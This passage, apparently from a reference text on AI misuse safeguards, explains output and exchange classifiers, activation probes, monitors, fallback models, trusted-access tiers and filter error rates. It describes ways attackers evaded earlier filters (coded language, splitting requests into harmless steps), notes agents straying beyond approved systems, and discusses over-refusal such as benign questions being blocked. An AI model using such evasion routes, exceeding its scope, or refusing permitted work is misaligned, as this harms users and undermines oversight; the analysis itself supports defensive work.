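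When the rule changes, the company can edit the constitution and generate new examples. But each label is just the category for which the model wrote the example, so experts have no chance to disagree about it. If the model misreads a clause, thousands of examples will contain the same mistake, so experts should still label a sample by hand.

Users see an answer appear a few words at a time, so a filter has to act before the answer is complete. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a cut-off. Training penalises wrong estimates at every token. In one version, the estimate at any point is the highest score so far, because the service can't take back what the user has already seen.

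The 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Each checked only its own half of the conversation, so attackers could evade them by using coded language or scattering a request among harmless material. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the filter needed about 50% more compute.

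To reduce compute, the researchers let a smaller classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first screening, since a flag only leads to a second check. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, which processes about 10% of the traffic. The smaller classifier therefore accounts for (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/10), or about 77%, of the total compute.

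The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. A probe uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The table puts the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report on a common scale.

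| System | How it checks | Cost (2025 design = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads both | About 1.5 |
| Two stages | A small classifier screens everything, a larger one decides | About 0.28 |
| Two stages with probes | A probe screens everything, then a second probe and a larger classifier decide together | Under 0.04 |

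Sharma and colleagues estimated that their filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If that figure applies to the first row of the table, the last row works out to an added cost of about 1%, but this estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models. The newest system also caused fewer refusals. The 2025 filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, while the newest system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on real traffic. These are shares of all traffic, so people who work in a filtered field will be blocked far more often than the averages suggest.

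Anthropic uses the same two-stage design for cybersecurity on Fable 5. It trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and simulated attacks, giving extra weight to long agent tasks because those make widespread abuse possible. On the ExploitBench browser test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so a long task can make substantial progress before the filter stops it.

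### OpenAI's layers for Astra

GPT-6 Astra has several layers of protection against misuse, starting with the model's own training. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse content that its safety policy disallows, and used simulated agent tasks to teach it to act safely, not only answer safely. In biology, OpenAI kept this training separate from the training of its classifiers so that the model and the classifiers would be less likely to fail on the same requests. For example, if two layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% of attacks get past both when their errors are unrelated, compared with 10% when they miss the same attacks.

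For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers monitor Astra's internal activations as it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the service pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

Another system scans every conversation in two steps. A fast topic classifier checks whether the content concerns either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner determines which part of the threat taxonomy, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks high-risk answers. Classifying by topic works well here because it only determines which conversations need a closer look, though topic would be a poor basis for a ban.

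The safety reasoner is stricter than the refusal training. For users outside trusted access, it also restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents, exploits that chain several flaws, and help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier. Astra may therefore begin an answer that the monitor blocks. This arrangement lets OpenAI loosen the monitor for a vetted laboratory without retraining the model.

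OpenAI also reviews accounts, and those that reach a set level of risk go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. Reviewers can act on dual-use work if they see signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. This catches some attacks that users split into harmless-looking steps. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI sanction one person without cutting off the whole application.

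### The stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary that it can switch on. Under this boundary, Astra refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally answer. A similar setting in biology covers a wider set of dual-use questions. OpenAI applies the stricter cybersecurity boundary to accounts it judges higher risk, and its monitors also use more context for these users.

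The calculation at the start of this reference shows why the right response to a request can depend on who sends it. If a harmful answer does 99 times as much damage as a legitimate one does good, blocking is better once more than 1% of senders intend harm. Perhaps only 0.1% of ordinary senders do, compared with 5% of those whose accounts have a suspicious history. The company should then answer ordinary senders and refuse those with suspicious accounts.

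However, an account history that looks suspicious often belongs to someone doing legitimate security work. OpenAI accepts that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It offers trusted access as the remedy. It would also be fair to tell users when the stricter boundary applies to them, because otherwise they may conclude that the model is bad at their work.

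### Matching the response to the evidence

A company has more choices than answering or refusing. The table sets out six responses and the evidence that suits each.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The request falls in an open category | Misses harm spread over many requests |
| Allow and monitor | One request proves little, but a pattern would prove more | The company must keep and search records |
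| Ask for verification | The answer depends on who is asking, and an honest user could prove it | Delays urgent work |
| Fall back to a weaker model | The filter is unsure, and the weaker model would add little to an attack | Honest users get a worse answer |
| Refuse | The category is closed to everyone | Attackers can reword and try again |
| Suspend the account | Evidence from many requests or from outside the conversation points to the person | A mistake stops all of the user's work |

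A single flag rarely justifies suspending an account. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain flag is 20 times as likely on an attacker's account as on an honest one. After one flag, the probability that the account belongs to an attacker is about 2%. It rises to 29% after two flags and 89% after three. This assumes that each flag is new evidence, which is often untrue. A virologist may set off the same filter every morning for the same innocent reason, and the hundredth flag adds almost nothing to the first. Reviewers should count different kinds of warning sign, because a raw total of flags could be very misleading.

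Fallback means passing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. They can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation. A fallback model has to be weak in the field that the filter protects, even if it is strong elsewhere. Biology and chemistry requests currently go to Opus 5, but requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques go to the older Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 is too good at exploits to be a safe substitute. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 5 built a full exploit in more than half of its attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

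Verification is useful when the decision to allow a request depends on who is making it. OpenAI, for example, may prompt a flagged user to apply for trusted access. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, users cannot get safeguards adjusted for prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, through the self-service application. This makes sense because proof of identity would not make those uses legitimate.

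Anthropic charges for some requests to Fable 5 that it blocks before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does so only for biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers, and frontier model development, the areas where it says its false positive rates are lowest. Honest users still pay when it blocks their requests in these areas by mistake.

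Suspensions are the hardest to justify. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes cases from the company's September 2026 misuse report. In one, a classifier blocked a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the project was linked to a military institute, and the requests came through a service that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Classifiers kept the researcher off the more capable models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had given only limited help.

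Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company could not assert that the scientists intended harm. A ban without proof of intent is defensible in biology because one success could kill so many people, and the concealment in the first case makes the ban easier to justify. But the ban did not end that operation, because its operator came back with new identities. Its platform also already redirected requests that Claude rejected to more permissive models from other companies.

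### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards applied to frontier language model development, such as the infrastructure for training very large models, and gave users no notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage from the system card. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

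Anthropic restricted the subject because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. According to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it hid the restriction so that it could target it more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. A visible safeguard would have taken longer because people can probe it for gaps, so it has to be robust.

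Critics reacted immediately to the hidden restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about people who develop AI to study diseases such as cancer.

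Some of these complaints are about the restriction itself, so a notice would not resolve them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* similarly argues that withholding the latest capabilities from AI research would probably have caused an uproar by itself. It also notes that Anthropic targeted something narrower than AI research in general.

The objections to secrecy are stronger. A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it instead of looking for help elsewhere, as they could after a refusal. Outside researchers who test the model can't tell whether their results reflect its ability or the safeguard. Secrecy also makes the low rate of false positives hard to check, since users can't report a mistake they don't know about. Anthropic did disclose the general policy, but users needed to know when it applied to them.

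Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Customers who use the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Any increase may have been small or temporary, because by September the company listed frontier model development among the categories with the fewest false positives.

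### How enforcement drifts from the text

A trained classifier responds to whatever features distinguished harmful from harmless examples in training, rather than to the written rule itself, and vocabulary is one of the easiest features to learn. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release and being switched to a weaker model, though no reasonable reading of a rule about dangerous biology would cover that question. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic had chosen to put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner.

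Filters can also check more than the rule describes. A usage policy mostly covers what people ask for, but Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a block with text that someone else wrote. Checking all of this text closes a route for attackers, but it makes a mistaken block much harder to understand.

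Different versions of a rule can also be in force at once. Sometimes this is deliberate, as with OpenAI's stricter monitor, and sometimes it happens because an update reaches some systems before others. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August for its own apps and platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until those services had the update, two customers could send the same model the same question and get different results.

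A filter may also be missing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its biology classifiers did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Smaller faults can be just as hard to see. During the 2025 tests of constitutional classifiers, an error in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer and before the service stopped.

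Testing the classifier alone would have missed both faults. After every change, engineers should run the rule's borderline examples through the complete service, on every platform and with each account type, and compare the results with the drafters' written answers. Where two layers are meant to differ, the drafters should write down the expected answer for each.

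## Exceptions for verified professionals

A rule based only on the text of a request has to treat an honest tester and an intruder alike, but evidence about the person can help distinguish them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company created its programme because restrictions meant to prevent harm had also made work harder for people acting in good faith.

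Suppose 8,000 legitimate testers and 800 intruders want exploits from a model, and the company checks everyone who applies. If 90% of the testers and 5% of the intruders pass, the company admits 7,200 testers and 40 intruders. The ratio of testers to intruders rises 18-fold, from 10:1 to 180:1, because testers are 18 times as likely to pass (90% divided by 5%). If everyone admitted sends the same number of requests, writing exploits for them is right unless the average harmful request does more than 180 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. But the check also turns away 800 legitimate testers, and the 40 admitted intruders now have a model that seldom refuses them.

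Verification also makes sanctions more effective. A banned user can easily return to an ordinary service under a new name, but needs a second convincing identity to get back into a verified programme. However, a passport can't show whether a client has agreed to a particular test, so the companies rely mostly on the applicant's word for that.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme had a single level. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as free and limited to the Opus and Sonnet models. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email from Anthropic to a successful applicant, lists activities the safeguards would stop blocking by default, including basic penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), red-teaming (imitating an attacker to test defences) and bug bounty work (finding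 flaws for a reward).

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added its more capable Mythos models to all of them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, attack tools, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
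| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Proof | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also evidence of an established testing team | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of the work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Main security controls | Multi-factor sign-in, access keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing connections, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
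| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The strictest documentation requirements start at Red Team Access. A testing firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify with a business registration at least a year old, two testers on staff with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. A company's own red team must show that its employer takes security seriously, for example with an audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

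All this is better evidence of experience than of honesty, since a skilled criminal can hold a certificate too. It still helps, because a year of traceable business takes a long time to fake and an established firm has a reputation to lose. In-house and government teams also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is a general promise, and applicants don't have to submit the permission for each later test. Organisations likewise attest to their own security controls.

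Some work stays forbidden in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent.

Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Running such a system is not enough to qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators. For example, a power company investigating an intrusion doesn't need a model that will attack a grid.

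### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August, Blue and Red, which loosen different layers of the company's safeguards. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue removes the filters around the model but leaves its training in place, so the model still refuses some requests, such as attacks on live production systems. Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less and to do specialised security work better. In one of OpenAI's examples, Sol refused, even with Blue, a request for a tool to get past the password prompts on a Mac and read a browser's stored cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, complied with the same request.

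The newer the model, the less Blue unlocks, as OpenAI sets out on its help page:

| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
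| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although a few have Red as an exception. Anthropic gives every tier the same models and varies what the safeguards allow, while OpenAI also varies the models. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can therefore use a Mythos model for defensive work. With Blue, the same researcher gets the standard safeguards on Astra and reduced refusals only on less capable models. Before Astra's release, OpenAI planned to open its advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first and to Blue members afterwards. So far, OpenAI has taken that second step only for organisations that also hold Red approval.

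### Access for biologists

Programmes in biology rely on the institution that supervises the work, because there is no owner who can give consent, as there is for a server. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes an arrangement for selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. OpenAI considered their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. For the selected institutions, the models could give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but safeguards still blocked anything associated with weapons.

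OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation. The research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. A vaccine laboratory that wants help with a respiratory virus meets this test easily, while a software company with the same request would have to explain why it needs the help. The test is sensible because an honest laboratory can pass it with almost no effort. However, it would not catch a dishonest employee of a suitable laboratory, whose requests would look like the laboratory's normal work.

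The exception matters because the standard monitor restricts help with ordinary laboratory problems. OpenAI's examples are troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and scaling up a restricted process. Vetted organisations can get help with narrowly defined work of this kind, but the highest-risk categories stay blocked and monitoring continues.

Anthropic has moved more slowly. *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to research groups whose leaders prove that they work at an academic or nonprofit institution, but this proof doesn't loosen any safeguards. The Fable models still block professional questions about biology and drug development, so these scientists have to use Opus models. At the time, Anthropic was setting up a separate programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos models,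 and had enrolled the first participants. *Made with Fable 5.1* confirms that the programme exists for Mythos 5.1 and that enrolment for scientists will open soon.

Members of the cybersecurity programme are still subject to the biology safeguards. The slower pace in biology is understandable, because a company can cut off a member who misuses an exploit and the software's maker can repair the flaw, but neither step has an equivalent once a pathogen is spreading. In the meantime, the safeguards also hinder biologists with legitimate questions.

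### How much Daybreak Blue changes

OpenAI tested Astra on defensive work with and without Daybreak Blue. The model completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with the standard safeguards and 92% with Blue. On red-teaming tasks, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Blue, Astra also completed 100% of tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. The model was the same in both runs, so nearly all of the difference comes from the safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rates rose similarly, from 5% to 90% on exploits and from 8% to 66% on red-teaming.

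A separate test covers more advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of these. When OpenAI introduced the test in August, Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore makes a great difference to everyday defence, but users need Red for the most advanced requests because Blue makes almost no difference to them.

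These figures are good evidence that the exception lets defenders do their work. But an impostor who gets into the programme can expect the same 92%, so the figures don't show how many members abuse their access, how often OpenAI notices, or how much harm follows. To learn that, OpenAI would have to count confirmed cases of abuse among members and estimate how many it had missed.

The 3.5% means that Astra with Blue fails to complete nearly all advanced requests, including those from honest specialists. It doesn't measure safety, partly because an attacker may need much less than a complete chain of exploits. Someone who already has access to a company's network, for instance, might need only a proof of concept for one unpatched flaw, which is the kind of request that Blue allows.

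The figures also apply to an arrangement that many members don't have. Astra refuses less under Blue only in organisations that OpenAI has also approved for Red. An individual member's figures are closer to the standard version's 2.4% and 7.4%.

### Who holds the access, and on what terms

An organisation can check its staff, supervise their work and withdraw access when they leave, whereas an individual can offer only an identity and a record. This is a fair reason to reserve the riskiest tiers for organisations, but one approval then covers people the AI company has never examined. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic restricts access to the team named in the application and counts every administrator towards the user limit. If an organisation using the developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces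 lose access until it is back under the limit.

**Customers.** OpenAI and Anthropic both limit ordinary membership to internal work, a major limit for security firms, which work mostly for clients. OpenAI refers these firms to a separate partner programme, while Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. In an approved managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model, and clients receive only finished work that staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

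Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can steer a model towards harm, but someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less room to do so. Anthropic's own scanning product runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns findings and suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. Limiting the output in this way reduces the need to verify users, so the capabilities can reach defenders who would never be approved for direct access, though it doesn't help testers whose job is to write exploits.

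Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally with no retention. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings, which the programme requires by default, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the records in cloud systems they control. OpenAI handles retention separately, and approval for Daybreak doesn't include an exemption. Security firms have good reason to want one, since their prompts may describe a client's unrepaired flaws. But without records, an AI company will struggle to notice a member who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests.

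Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's help page gives an end date for approvals, although Anthropic makes members replace their access keys every week. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a violation, but it isn't a violation when someone changes jobs, an accreditation lapses or a firm changes owners. A yearly renewal would catch most of these changes, and an honest firm could resubmit much the same documents. OpenAI keeps reduced refusals off by default, and members using its coding app switch them on when they need them. This prevents accidents, but a thief who controls the account can also switch them on.

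### Stolen accounts and unreliable agents

Verified accounts are attractive to steal because they get fewer refusals. In the calculation above, 40 intruders passed the check. If thieves also take over one in every 100 honest accounts, they add 72 dishonest users, and the ratio of honest to dishonest users falls from 180:1 to about 64:1. Better identity checks would not stop those 72, because the accounts' real owners passed honestly.

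OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised trusted identities and members who exceed their approved scope. Individual members get only standard access unless they turn on OpenAI's stronger account security, and since September they have also had to use physical security keys. Anthropic's user limits help too, because smaller teams are less likely to have an account stolen. If thieves take over one account in 200 each year, a team of 75 has about a 31% chance of losing at least one that year, compared with about 12% for a team of 25. OpenAI still tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that the extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

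Verification also doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards carries extra risk from misuse and from misalignment, where the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. An honest tester can start an agent on an approved system and find that it has moved on to a system belonging to someone else. OpenAI advises members to run such work in isolated environments and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the agent takes them. These measures deserve as much attention as the identity check, particularly after the July attack on Hugging Face, which began with agents in a test.

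### Who is left out

Independent researchers can't apply for the top tiers at either company. Many of them do the same work as professional red teams, and some find flaws that large companies miss. The October change moved penetration testing and exploit development with Anthropic's newest models into a tier they can't join. Bug bounty hunters can still use Defense Access to confirm that a flaw is real, but confirming a flaw is hard to distinguish from building an exploit for it.

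The early membership of OpenAI's programme also favoured large organisations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had signed up by April, eight of them banks or investment firms. One of OpenAI's criteria is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity. This measures influence more than trustworthiness, so a bank will score better than a volunteer who maintains one important program. But OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to security work and invited smaller teams to apply. Anthropic's separate route for small testing firms is better because these firms provide different proof but get the same access.

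For foreign applicants, Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone diverts the capability or compels the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI is restricting access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions. Both policies are separate from any export controls.

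The concern about compelled access is reasonable, since even an honest firm may have to obey its government. But a hospital in a country that can compel access needs defending as much as any other, and its security team can't remove the concern by earning a certificate. The companies could reduce the unfairness by publishing which countries or legal powers count against an applicant. They could also offer these defenders tools that return only patches and alerts.

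Improving the public rule also reduces the number of people who need an exception. When Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, people who needed only that no longer had to prove who they were.

### Waiting for approval

Attackers can act while defenders wait for approval. An earlier version of Anthropic's instructions set a review target of seven business days for all applicants. Anthropic now aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target. Members who use Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

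Anthropic makes delays less harmful by giving applicants a lower tier, if they qualify for it, while it considers the higher one. This helps in an emergency because Defense Access already covers incident response. But a two-day wait would still have been too long for the Hugging Face staff whose requests the filters blocked during an attack. Organisations should apply before they need access, though those with the smallest security teams are the least likely to think of it. A short provisional approval for incident response, with close monitoring, would help them.

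There is little public evidence on approvals. The email to the successful applicant documents one, and *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports another, for a security company. Successful applicants have more reason to announce the result than rejected ones, so these cases don't show how often applications are rejected. Neither company's help page gives the number of applicants, the share approved or how long decisions actually take. With those figures, broken down by tier, country and size of organisation, outsiders could judge whether the companies treat similar applicants alike.

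### Who decides who is a defender

Anthropic reviews applications itself and can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI also decides for itself, and states that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval. Both sell security tools, so some applicants are also their competitors. A refusal could put a testing firm at a serious disadvantage even if no one at the AI company intended it.

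The companies can reply that they need the power to refuse applicants because they will take the blame if a member misuses the model. They also rely on outside bodies to accredit people or credit them with finding flaws. This makes favouritism harder, but any bias in those bodies carries over into the companies' decisions.

Government involvement is another possible check, because officials may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out. Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation for its Specialized Access tier. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier scheme for organisations that protect critical software, move into this tier without a new approval for current models. The United States also has its own interests in who can attack a power grid, so its involvement is likely to reassure an American utility more than a foreign one.

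Governments may also want exceptions. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company considers before it changes the rules for a public agency, including the agency's legal powers and how much independent and democratic oversight it has. Anthropic might allow a carefully selected agency to analyse foreign intelligence, but not to carry out malicious cyber operations. The exceptions cover only models at a lower level of Anthropic's safety scale. Oversight is a good test for private organisations too, because a red team that answers to an independent board is safer than one that answers only to its own manager.

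An applicant refused by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but Anthropic also reviews the new application. An appeal to security professionals outside the company would be fairer. They could read the application and the reasons for the refusal in confidence, without seeing how the classifiers work.

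## Measuring the errors and correcting the rule

After a company has written its rule, trained its filters and approved its trusted users, it still has to measure how often it blocks legitimate work and how often it helps an attacker. Both figures are easy to misread because attacks are so rare.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests in a day and 100 of them are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 95 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. This happens even though the filter makes the right decision on 99.9% of requests, because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one.

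The share of flags that are correct is the filter's precision. If π is the share of requests that are malicious, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it flags, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the example, π is 0.00001. For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 105,000.

Adding a second check is an easier way to improve precision. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and only 2% of the false ones, about 90 true flags and 200 false ones remain, so 31% of the remaining flags are correct. But the two checks together miss about 10 attacks instead of 5. This calculation assumes that the checks err independently, as layered monitors ideally do. If both react to the same words, the second might keep 20% of the false flags. Then 2,000 false flags would remain, and precision would be about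 4%.

How much precision a company needs depends on what it does with a flag. If one reviewer can handle 100 flags a day, the company would need about 100 reviewers for the first filter alone, but only three for the two checks together. A precision of 31% is good enough for choosing which conversations staff should read, but far too low for suspending accounts automatically. For a fallback in biology, even 1% may be acceptable, because the user loses little and a missed attack could be disastrous.

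Precision also depends on how many of the requests are malicious. If attackers sent 1,000 malicious requests instead of 100, the first filter's precision would rise to about 9% without any change to the filter. A company can't conclude from better precision alone that its filter has improved.

### What happens when the cut-off moves

Lowering a classifier's cut-off score catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. The table shows three hypothetical cut-offs applied to the same 10 million requests.

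| Cut-off | Malicious requests caught, of 100 | Legitimate requests blocked | Extra legitimate requests blocked per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 1,000 | |
| Middle | 95 | 10,000 | 600 |
| Low | 99 | 100,000 | 22,500 |

The choice depends on the last column. If a missed attack does 5,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the company should move from the high cut-off to the middle one and stop there. If it does a million times as much, which is conceivable in biology, the low cut-off is better. This applies the expected-loss rule for thresholds one step at a time.

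A better classifier might still catch 95 attacks while blocking only 1,500 legitimate requests. But a company could also cut wrongful blocks to 1,500 by raising the old classifier's cut-off, which would let more attacks through. Users would notice the same improvement either way, so telling the two apart would require counting the missed attacks.

A low miss rate can mislead in the same way, since a model that refuses every request has a miss rate of zero. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest GPT-6 model, withstood 87.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol withstood 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

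### Counting wrongful blocks and misses

**Expert-labelled test sets** can measure both errors, because experts have already decided the right answer to each request. The number of examples limits how low an error rate a test can support. If a filter misses none of n harmful requests, its true miss rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A claim of "under 1%" therefore requires 300 harmful requests without a miss, and "under 0.1%" requires 3,000. Even then, the claim applies only to requests like those in the test. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such a test is useful for comparing two models, but not for estimating how many users a mistake affects.

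**Samples of real traffic** can show how many users are affected by wrongful blocks. In the example above, experts could label 500 flags chosen at random from the 10,000 and get a good estimate of how many are false. Misses are much harder to find. The first filter lets through 5 malicious requests among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would have about a 0.5% chance of including any of them, and reviewers would have to read about 4.5 million to raise that chance to 95%. Even if the sample included a malicious request, reviewers might not recognise it as an attack.

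Reviewers find more misses per hour if they look where misses are most likely, such as just below the cut-off or in the earlier conversations of accounts that the company later banned. But the company can then estimate the total number of misses only if it records how likely it was to pick each request.

Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of attackers. Suppose the classifier catches 60 attackers in a month. Investigators working from outside tips find 20, and the classifier had already caught 15 of them. If those 20 are typical, the classifier catches three quarters of attackers, so there were about 80 in all. Both searches probably find mostly careless attackers, in which case the estimate is too low.

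**Appeals** provide evidence only about wrongful blocks, because an attacker who gets an answer has no reason to report it. Anthropic asks users of Fable 5 to report blocks that seem unrelated to the restricted subjects or that keep interrupting legitimate work, and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. A researcher whose work is interrupted every morning will probably complain, but a student who gets a slightly worse answer from the fallback model probably won't, and nobody could have appealed against Fable 5's hidden safeguard while it operated. The number of appeals is therefore a poor estimate of how often a filter errs, though appeals can reveal kinds of mistake that nobody thought to include in a test set.

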